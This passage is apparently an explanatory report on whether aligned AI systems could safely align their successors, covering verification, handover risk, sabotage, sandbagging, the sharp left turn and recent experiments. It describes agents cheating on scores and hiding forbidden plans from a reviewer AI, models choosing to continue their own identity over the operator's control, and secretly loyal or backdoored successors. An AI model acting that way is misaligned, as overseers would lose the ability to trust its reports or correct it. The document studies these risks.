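The 2025 post largely avoids this problem by relying on obedience. An AI that reliably follows instructions will try to align its successor because people tell it to, whether or not it cares about the successor's goals. The premise then depends on whether the AI also follows instructions when it works on successors, which is easier to test than a theory about ideal agents.

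An AI might also prefer not to build a successor. Good (1962) remarked in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This reluctance would slow an explosion, but wouldn't necessarily make it less safe. An aligned system that wasn't sure it could pass on its aims would have a good reason to wait.

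### Can they verify a successor?

The 2025 post offers two ways for a weaker system to check a stronger one. The first is to divide the checking among many agents. A 24-month project might be too much for one 12-month agent to judge, but a hundred such agents could each examine a part.

In the second, the weaker system has the answers. Suppose the 12-month agents search old records for questions that were hard to predict at the time but have since been answered, such as which of two drugs did better in a trial. The agents couldn't have predicted the answers, but they can use them to grade a stronger system that hasn't seen them. This is a good way to train and measure ability, but it is less useful for checking aims, because a system could forecast drug trials perfectly and still have aims its developers don't share.

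Checking a successor's aims may require looking inside it. The post suggests that AI could do this better than people, since two AI systems might "think" in the same language. That advantage would be greatest for a successor with a similar design, but Aschenbrenner expects designs to change a great deal during an explosion. He also thinks later systems will almost certainly stop reasoning in English, because it is inefficient. People would then also lose one of their best ways of checking.

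Aschenbrenner also suggests testing the checks by training a model to misbehave in certain situations and seeing whether the usual safety training removes the fault. Early experiments showed that some planted faults survive. A generation of AI researchers could run tests like this on every new model, which would show how often they miss planted faults, but not how often they miss other faults.

A reader of the post asked how people would supervise AI that was doing alignment research, since even programming agents still cheated on short tasks. The reply was that people wouldn't need to. If superintelligent systems were building vast structures around the sun, for example, slightly weaker superintelligent systems would supervise them. The important question would be whether those supervisors were aligned, which would depend on whoever trained them, and so on back to the first systems.

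This position is consistent, but it makes safety depend on every check working. The post's reason for optimism is that the effort spent on checking grows with the ability of the systems being checked. Critics doubt this is enough, because small errors could build up from one generation to the next.

### Would they get the time and computing power?

If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast while alignment research continues at human speed, then after a year capabilities will have advanced by what used to take ten years, and alignment by only one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the most frightening scenarios are like this. If making systems safe takes a lot of work, AI has to do much of that work too.

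AI systems could supply plenty of researchers to work on alignment. The 2025 post imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each working at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work, by the post's estimate far more than the whole field has done so far. But each copy would have only two and a half years of thinking time. If a solution needs five years of discoveries that each build on the last, adding more copies won't produce it in three months. The post acknowledges that this could be a problem and suggests that AI systems might help to arrange a short national or international pause.

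The copies also need chips, which the company could use to make its models more capable instead. Aschenbrenner thinks companies should be willing to commit a large fraction of their computing power to automated alignment research during an explosion. He also wants very high confidence in the available methods before each tenfold increase in effective compute. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that developers also need enough time at every stage, and may have to hold back capabilities to get it.

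This premise is mostly about the developers, because an aligned system does what they intend. If they tell it to build a successor within days and skip the checks, it may well do so.

### How the case changes with timing

If AI research is automated before AI reaches human level, the first systems will be weaker in many ways. A model that can improve a training algorithm but can't negotiate, run a business or plan a long deception is easier to check, and less dangerous if it is misaligned. Chalmers thought limited systems might be a useful first step for similar reasons.

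But an AI that is below human level overall could still be above it at some tasks. Aschenbrenner expects AI to be superhuman at coding and mathematics by the time it can do the parts of research that are hardest for it. People would then have trouble checking its code, even if they could easily see that its plans were poor.

The first systems may also be bad at judging alignment. Researchers can quickly test whether a training algorithm is faster, but they have no quick test for whether a new model will still follow instructions when it has far more power. So AI might become excellent at building successors before it can judge well whether to trust them.

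Leike saw a version of this danger in his own plan. Most of the work in experimental alignment research resembles ordinary AI research, so an AI that can do one can probably do the other, and it might speed up capabilities more than alignment. He replied that companies would automate AI research anyway. Readers discussing *A minimal viable product for alignment* identified the order of events as one of the main points of disagreement. The plan fails if people build systems that can't be made safe without new ideas before AI has produced much useful alignment research.

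This problem is smaller if the explosion starts at human level, because AI that matches capable people at nearly all cognitive work should be about as good as they are at alignment research. But when the explosion began, people would be close to the limit of what they can check and would have little experience with AI that does research by itself. If the explosion starts long after human level, people could spend years testing such systems first, and the base case would rest on much better evidence.

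Speed also matters, because the induction depends on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last. Suppose each generation takes three months. If ten years of progress happen in one year, there are four generations, each two and a half years ahead of the one before, which is about the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. If the same progress takes five years, there are 20 generations, each six months ahead. Companies could make the jumps smaller by updating models between major training runs, but somebody would have to check every update.

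## How alignment could be lost from one generation to the next

No handover from one generation of AI to the next is certain to preserve alignment, so a long chain of handovers could fail even if each one would probably work. This differs from mathematical induction, which can run through infinitely many steps because each step is certain.

### The arithmetic of handovers

Suppose each aligned generation has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor. The chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each handover has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. But Chalmers's example takes 49 generations to reach 100 times human intelligence, and over that many handovers a 1% risk each time gives a 39% chance of at least one failure.

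The best reply is that the risk could fall with each generation, because each aligned system should be better at alignment research than the one before and so might make fewer mistakes. Suppose the first handover has a 5% chance of failing and each later one has half the risk of the last. The risks are then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 10%, so the whole chain has at least a 90% chance of succeeding, however long it is.

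| Chance that each handover fails | All of 10 succeed | All of 49 succeed | Chain of unlimited length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 1% every time | 90% | 61% | 0% |
| 5%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 86% | 80% | 0% |
| 5%, then half the previous risk each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the third row the risk keeps falling, but too slowly for the total to stay finite. Ord's generation times of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months also shrink too slowly for their total to be finite. In practice this may not matter much, because nobody needs an unlimited number of generations, and an 80% chance that alignment survives 49 handovers is far better than 8%.

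A lot depends on whether the risk of losing alignment falls over the first few handovers. Each generation brings better researchers, but it also has to check a successor that does more complicated work and has more ways to misbehave. Nobody has measured whether the researchers improve faster than the checking gets harder.

It also matters whether failures are independent. Suppose the 5% is the chance that the whole method is unsound, and that a sound method works every time. A chain of any length then has a 95% chance of succeeding, because surviving the first handover shows that the method is sound. A shared cause of failure is much worse when it affects several checks on the same successor. If three checks each miss 10% of misaligned systems, one misaligned system in a thousand gets past all three when the checks fail independently, but one in ten does when they all miss the same systems.

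The table also assumes that a handover either works or fails for good, but alignment could drift a little at a time. Suppose each handover adds one unit of error. If each generation corrects half the error it inherits, the total never goes above two units. After ten handovers, the total is ten units if no error is corrected, and about 16 if each generation makes the inherited error 10% worse. The "basin of instruction following" amounts to the claim that AI systems would correct more error than they add. That is plausible for an AI that knows its own faults and wants to fix them, but an AI can't correct a fault it regards as good behaviour.

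### A false base case

The first systems might only appear to be aligned. Every later handover could then work perfectly and still pass on the wrong aims. If there is a 20% chance that the first systems are misaligned and nobody notices, even the chain that succeeds 90% of the time gives only a 72% chance of a good outcome.

A single unaligned AI could also deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it, which Ord lists among the dangers of recursive self-improvement. An AI that builds its successor writes the training code, selects the data and probably runs many of the tests. It could therefore train the new model to behave well in anything that looks like a test and to follow the old model's aims otherwise. If Omohundro is right that systems protect their goals, it would also have a motive. The corruption could begin at any generation, so aligning the first systems wouldn't rule it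 out.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that such an AI would have to disobey instructions on a research task much like the ones it was trained on, where developers have the best evidence that it obeys. They would have far less reason to trust an AI put in charge of an army and told to do whatever it thought best. This is a good reply if developers can tell when the AI cheats on research tasks, but if they can't, training may have taught it to cheat on them.

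Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that rogue AIs would probably have to solve an alignment problem of their own eventually. If alignment is very hard, a misaligned AI can't be confident that its successor will share its aims, so it may prefer not to build one. That makes a long line of secretly loyal successors less likely. This is little comfort to people, though, because an AI that tried and failed to align its successor would produce one with aims nobody intended.

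Carlsmith also doubts that the first capable systems would have secret plans. In April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time had any, and if AI research is automated soon, the first capable systems may resemble those models. An AI also may not need long-term goals to contribute to a long-term project, because a company could give it short tasks and judge each one by its immediate results. But relying on short tasks fits poorly with an induction that starts from AI systems trusted with 12-month projects, since an AI that can stick to a plan for a year is closer to having long-term goals.

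There may be no clear first generation to check for alignment. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* predicts that by the time an AI is superhuman at safety research, companies will already have deployed AI in many places where it could do enormous harm. Many systems from several companies would then have to be aligned from the start. The essay therefore recommends always spending a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power on safety, instead of waiting for an AI scientist to solve the problem.

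### Sabotage and persuasive mistakes

Carlsmith's essay is mainly about how automated alignment research could fail even if AI is clever enough to do it. His goal is a version of Leike's minimal viable product that safely matches top human experts at every part of alignment research. Building this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could eventually build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this system first and probably reach aligned superintelligence sooner.

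One danger is that the AI is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. Another is that it has no hidden aim but makes mistakes that people find convincing. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code. A careful reviewer may catch most honest mistakes, but an employee who wants the company to fail will put the bug where the reviewer is least likely to look. He might also hold back his best ideas, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers can't detect this just by checking the work he hands in.

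An AI can mislead people without such a plan. A reader of *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* recalled an early experiment in which people rated a simulated robot hand's attempts to hold a ball. The hand learned to look as if it was holding the ball, because that was easier than holding it and the raters couldn't tell the difference. An AI that learns from ratings of its research could similarly learn to write arguments that only look sound.

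Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute develop this second danger in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They assume for the sake of argument that no system is scheming. In their version of the induction, people and copies of one agent do research on the next agent, then estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which helps to assess the one after it. This process can fail if an estimate is wrong and everyone believes it.

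Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine the results. Suppose there is an even chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten studies each use a test that an aligned agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave. The assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and if it is false, every agent passes all ten tests. After ten passes, the chance that the agent is scheming is then about 17%, even though no single study contains an error.

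Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes by AI might be harder to catch than mistakes by people:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI makes mistakes that no human would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
- Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence.
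- Agents may write more than people can read, or use arguments that people can't follow.

Agents may also begin to choose their own measures of success. At present, people usually choose the measure and agents try to improve the score. If agents choose a flawed measure, the flaw can spread to all the research that relies on it, including research on later generations.

Human scientists make many mistakes too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects such errors, but argue that this may not be possible in alignment research, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly contrasted alignment research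 with research that makes AI more capable, where companies can measure progress by revenue and recover from a failed training run. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment research.

### Carlsmith's qualified hope

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can check a large part of alignment research. He compares it with other kinds of work based on how people judge the results. Some work has a score to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Physics and biology have fewer simple scores, but experiments and mathematics still settle many disputes. In philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and they often never agree.

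Much alignment research resembles biology, with the advantage that researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment within hours. What Carlsmith calls conceptual research is the hardest part to check. It includes deciding which dangers to prepare for and whether the evidence as a whole justifies trusting a new system. He is cautiously optimistic that developing the first trustworthy AI researchers won't require major conceptual breakthroughs that nobody can test.

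He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways to check the rest. For example, researchers could train an AI on physics but withhold the latest results in string theory. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with its help. If they succeeded, it would show that people can get good research out of an AI in a field they can't judge themselves. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them.

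Another method is to train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. If its skill or honesty carries over, that is some evidence that it will also carry over to problems too hard for people to check. A scheming AI could spoil this evidence by behaving well until it reached those problems. Carlsmith therefore thinks companies must prevent scheming, detect it, or check the AI's work so thoroughly that scheming can't do much harm. He finds the last option frightening and would use it only temporarily.

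Commercial incentives may also help, because companies that want AI to design medicines or plan business strategies need ways to judge work that has no simple score. But companies may solve the problem too late if most of an intelligence explosion happens before they turn to other sciences. A mistake about a medicine is also usually easier to survive than a mistake about a superintelligence.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that these methods are promising but doubt they are ready. A method's success on problems whose answers people can check doesn't directly show that it works on problems whose answers they can't. Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones helps only if somebody can combine the results, and existing methods have no good way to do that when the easier judgements share the same uncertainties.

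Carlsmith's plan looks strongest at producing a large amount of useful evidence and weakest at deciding whether that evidence is enough. The induction requires that decision at every handover. Practising on past cases with known answers should help, but those cases will all involve systems weaker than the one people are deciding whether to trust.

### The sharp left turn

Even if most handovers are safe, one could be much more dangerous than the rest. If nine handovers each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds only 10% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 9%.

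Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted a break of this kind, which he called a "sharp left turn". He argued that AI will at some point begin to work very well in areas far beyond its training and become able to reshape the world, as humans can and chimpanzees can't. He expected its alignment not to carry over in the same way. In a follow-up post, he added that the change would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had.

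Yudkowsky and Soares gave a version of this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises it, developers train AI on tasks they can grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. Many aims would produce the same good behaviour in those situations. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants people to say "you are so helpful" may act identically. Once the second AI is powerful enough, it could replace people with puppets that say the words. Training never penalised this because the AI couldn't do it then. Yudkowsky and Soares think most aims an AI might end up with would be incompatible with human survival.

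The 2025 post accepts that this could happen but denies that it is nearly certain. One critic of the post thought that such even-handedness can be a mistake. Someone might think the last digit of 139! (every whole number from 1 to 139 multiplied together) is equally likely to be any digit, but it must be 0 because 10 is one of the numbers. The critic thought Yudkowsky's argument was similarly hard to doubt once understood. But people who have studied that argument still disagree about it, while everyone who follows the reasoning about 139! accepts the answer. Carlsmith, for example, criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He hopes to make AI labour safe to use by controlling both what AI systems can do and what they want.

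The main reply to the sharp left turn is that gradual progress gives people time to correct mistakes. A commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, argues that developers learn from every generation of models and can add whatever was missing to the next one's training. If each step is small, they never have to make a dangerous leap. A critic paraphrased this, in a deliberately uncharitable way, as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

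The comment conceded that recursive self-improvement, especially without a human involved, could "blow up this argument". Ord similarly warns that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful ones. So the reply is weakest in a fast intelligence explosion, where people most need it.

Smooth progress in ability may also not be enough to keep AI safe, because a slight improvement from one month to the next could make an AI able to escape its developers' control for the first time. Its earlier good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it would act from then on, since it may have behaved well only because it had no better option. Developers can make this change less sudden by giving a new system authority gradually, but they can't safely test how it would behave if nobody could stop it.

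Some people think that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review that ends up mostly pessimistic, traces part of the disagreement over this to different assumptions about how much AI will act on its own and how much people will supervise it. If that is right, the two sides may be describing different kinds of intelligence explosion. Experience with closely supervised models supports the optimists, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems that train one another without human supervision.

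### The Löbian obstacle

To stop risk building up over many handovers, each AI could prove that its successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this idea in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). A series of agents "tiles" if each one approves a successor with similar goals and ways of deciding, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The post explains why proof might be preferable to testing. If developers test each change and accept a 1% chance of disaster each time, the total risk grows with every change. A correct mathematical proof is as reliable as its axioms, the basic statements it starts from. If the axioms are true, relying on a thousand correct proofs is no riskier than relying on one.

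But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most obvious way to do this conflicts with a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose an AI called A acts only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. A is trying to build B, a smarter AI that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.

1. A must prove that building B is safe, so it must prove that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can't predict exactly what B will do, because B is cleverer. It knows only that B will have proved each of its actions safe.
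3. A therefore needs to prove a general principle: if these axioms prove that an action is safe, then it is safe.
4. Löb's theorem applies to any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It shows that they can prove "if we can prove this statement, it is true" only when they can already prove the statement itself.
5. A hasn't proved all of B's future actions safe, so it can't prove the principle and can't approve B.

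The obstacle arises even if B is perfectly safe and reasons exactly as A does. A could approve a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the obstacle as an inability to form trust through formal proof.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the problem in some simple cases but left it unsolved for agents that reason with probabilities. The post says the work is very far from how a realistic AI would operate. It compares the work to describing how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. Such a description doesn't explain how to build a real chess program, but it does show that the writer understands the game. One commenter questioned why this model of self-improvement was more relevant than, say, the Chinese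 economy, which also improves itself.

The commenter had a point, because today's AI systems don't choose actions by proving theorems. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An AI that only needs to be 99% confident in its successor may therefore avoid the obstacle.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this observation in *Understanding Trust* by sketching proofs that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected value has no reason to change how it will decide in future. The agent follows updateless decision theory, so it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the simplest version, it chooses its whole plan at once. If the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it thinks, it gains nothing by changing itself, because it could have included the same behaviour in the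 plan.

We learn little about trust from that version, because a single calculation makes all the decisions. In a more realistic version, the agent makes each decision separately, which can trap it in a worse outcome. Suppose it has to press either a green or a red button, twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it pressed red the first time, it will press red again, even though green twice would have been better. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent avoids such traps.

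The proofs also assume that the AI can judge how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are, much as if you knew how strong your next chess move would be before you had found it. The paper calls even the improved results it aims for "woefully unrealistic". Like Omohundro's argument, the proofs apply to bad goals as well as good ones.

An AI can also decide whether to trust its successor by testing it, as companies already do before releasing models. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. But proof was attractive because it would keep risk from accumulating over generations, whereas an AI that relies on tests has to accept some chance of error at every handover.

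## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems aligning their successors

By late 2026, researchers had separately studied several parts of the argument that aligned AI systems would produce aligned successors: whether AI can do alignment research, whether a weaker model can train a stronger one, and what a model passes on when another model learns from its output. The most encouraging results suggest that AI systems are able to do alignment work, at least when people already know which fault they want to remove.

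### Removing known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train ten common faults out of small open models.

| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because the user has disguised it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or in a tool's output |
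| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of the goal instead of what the user wants |
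| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score. The agents could read one another's results. The rules forbade them to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method.

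Each fault had three to five public tests. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve the model on even one test scores zero overall. With two tests, a method that closes 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other scores 40%. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

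According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the leading method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

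Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the people had one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

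Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results either. The agents may therefore not need help choosing a method, although people had already chosen the faults and the tests. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research, and he groups it with conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about unnoticed errors applies mainly to conceptual work, where no agreed test exists.

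Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. A few attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. No method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating.

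The true rate could be higher, since the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8 and might share the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because this model's attempts to misbehave still tend to show in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of later models.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on one experiment, although Anthropic staff took part in both.

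### Weaker models as teachers

If a system has to align a more capable successor, the teacher will know less than the student. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this with existing models, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation:

1. Train a weak model on correct answers to some task.
2. Let it label new questions, including the ones it gets wrong.
3. Train a strong model on those labels.
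4. Compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers.

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct answers. If it reaches 80% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has closed two-thirds of the gap. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that in the original experiments, a GPT-4-level model closed a substantial part of the gap with only a GPT-2-level teacher. The strong model didn't simply copy its teacher's mistakes, probably because it had already learned a lot about the task and the labels mostly showed it how to apply what it had learned.

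In a later paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report that the simple version fails when the training questions differ in kind from those the models face later. The strong model often ends up worse than its weak teacher. This is a serious limit because a successor will meet many situations that its predecessor never saw, but the paper's improved method did better.

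Systematic mistakes by the teacher are another problem. A student can average away random labeling errors, but a teacher that always approves of confident answers will teach overconfidence. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that training on biased labels doesn't lead to the right answer, however many labels there are. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also points to evidence of "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model behaves well only on matters its teacher understands.

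A weak model may be more useful as a critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. Training on this process improved strong models' scores on tests of reasoning and alignment. The critic doesn't need to be able to answer the question correctly, but its criticism mustn't be misleading.

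The supervision problem on which Anthropic's agents far outdid two researchers was a version of this one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The agents found their best method using data on which chatbot replies people prefer, and it also worked on mathematics and coding. Another of their methods failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

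The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On the coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of this. They used the chat data for the main result partly because it was harder to exploit. An AI that took a shortcut like these while aligning its successor would report success without making the successor any better aligned.

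Chen and colleagues came closer to a real handover. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, before it had gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Sonnet 5's 156. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

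The result is impressive for so little data, and it fits the claim that a system can align one slightly more capable than itself. But the early version had already learned some good behaviour from its initial training. Sonnet 5 also worked directly to raise the score that Chen and colleagues used for the comparison, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did. They didn't test whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

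A single handover also can't show how the shortfall would change over later ones. If every later model aligned its successor equally well, the score would stay at 65%. If each handover kept only nine-tenths of the previous score, it would fall to about 25% after nine more handovers.

### What models choose for a successor

An AI system that can align its successor may not choose to do so in the way its developers want. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. For one version of each model, "I" meant the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For the other versions, it meant a single running process, a whole family of models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The training texts contained no wishes, plans or value judgements.

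Hao and Ho then asked each version to configure a more capable successor. Each version could make the successor follow the operator, follow the older version first, or continue the older version's identity.

| What the model takes itself to be | Follows the operator | Follows the older model first | Continues the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added identity | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Its weights | 85% | 4% | 11% |
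| A running process | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Its model family | 43% | 8% | 48% |
| Its goal | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Its preferences | 41% | 17% | 43% |

A successor has new weights and runs as a new process, but it can belong to the same model family or have the same goal. The models changed their choices most when the successor could still count as "I".

This gives some support to Omohundro's view that systems protect their goals, and it shows that little training may be needed to bring out that tendency. A model that makes this choice puts its own continuation ahead of the operator's control, whether or not it is aligned. Even the models with no added identity chose to pass on their own preferences in 98% of answers when the options were only about whether the successor would keep them.

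The models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations and had no real successor to configure, so the percentages may be weak evidence of what an agent would do during actual research. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) describes a more reassuring experiment, in which models could edit the documents that set out their guiding principles. Every model added rules to be more honest, to protect people more carefully from harm, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of its developer. However, a model can write good rules without following them, and its developer may not have intended the change in priorities.

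### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A successor might also inherit something that nobody chose to pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
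2. They throw away any answer that contains anything besides numbers.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes names the cat.

The instruction about cats also slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, though a person reading the lists would see only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that the effect depends on a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written something else. Hiding those places from the student mostly removes the effect.

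Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same original network, or base model. According to their explanation, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers changes the student's network in much the same direction as the teacher's network had changed, if the two started out the same.

Several later experiments also found no transfer between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting letters, instead of a preference. A teacher that could count letters with 98% accuracy answered unrelated questions, and students were trained on its answers. A student with the same base got better at counting letters, though it stayed far behind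 the teacher, while a student with a different base stayed at about 10%.

But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in starting weights, training data, size or design, so transfer may not strictly require a shared base model.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears when training adjusts the whole network instead of a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* says the effect doesn't require adapters. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the introductory text the student sees. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it saw the same introduction as in training and in 13% when it saw none, compared with 9% for the original model.

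If a shared base is necessary, a company could stop this kind of inheritance by training each successor from scratch. Updating an existing model with text written by an earlier version would be riskier. This conflicts with the advice to keep generations close together, because frequent small updates keep the same base and so let hidden traits pass from one version to the next. If a shared base isn't necessary, even training from scratch might not help.

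Good traits could transfer in the same way, but developers can't rely on getting an exact copy. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a trait that only resembles the teacher's. Most of the experiments concern harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, but *Beyond Owls* also reports the transfer of backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. A misaligned AI that wanted a secretly loyal successor would need to transfer something like a backdoor, though nobody has shown a model doing this on its own initiative.

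### Repeated training on a model's own output

Small errors could build up if each version of a model learns from the last. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied this in two open models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3. They trained each model to respond to a plain request the way it had responded when the request came with an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent". The updated model then became the teacher for the next round.

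The experiment used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. After the models trained on their own refusals, Phi-4 complied with 94% of other harmful requests, up from 26%, and Qwen3 complied with 97%, up from 31%. The cue "I like Owls" had a similar effect. The cue "Do not help with my request" didn't make the models less safe, so the effect depends on the extra text.

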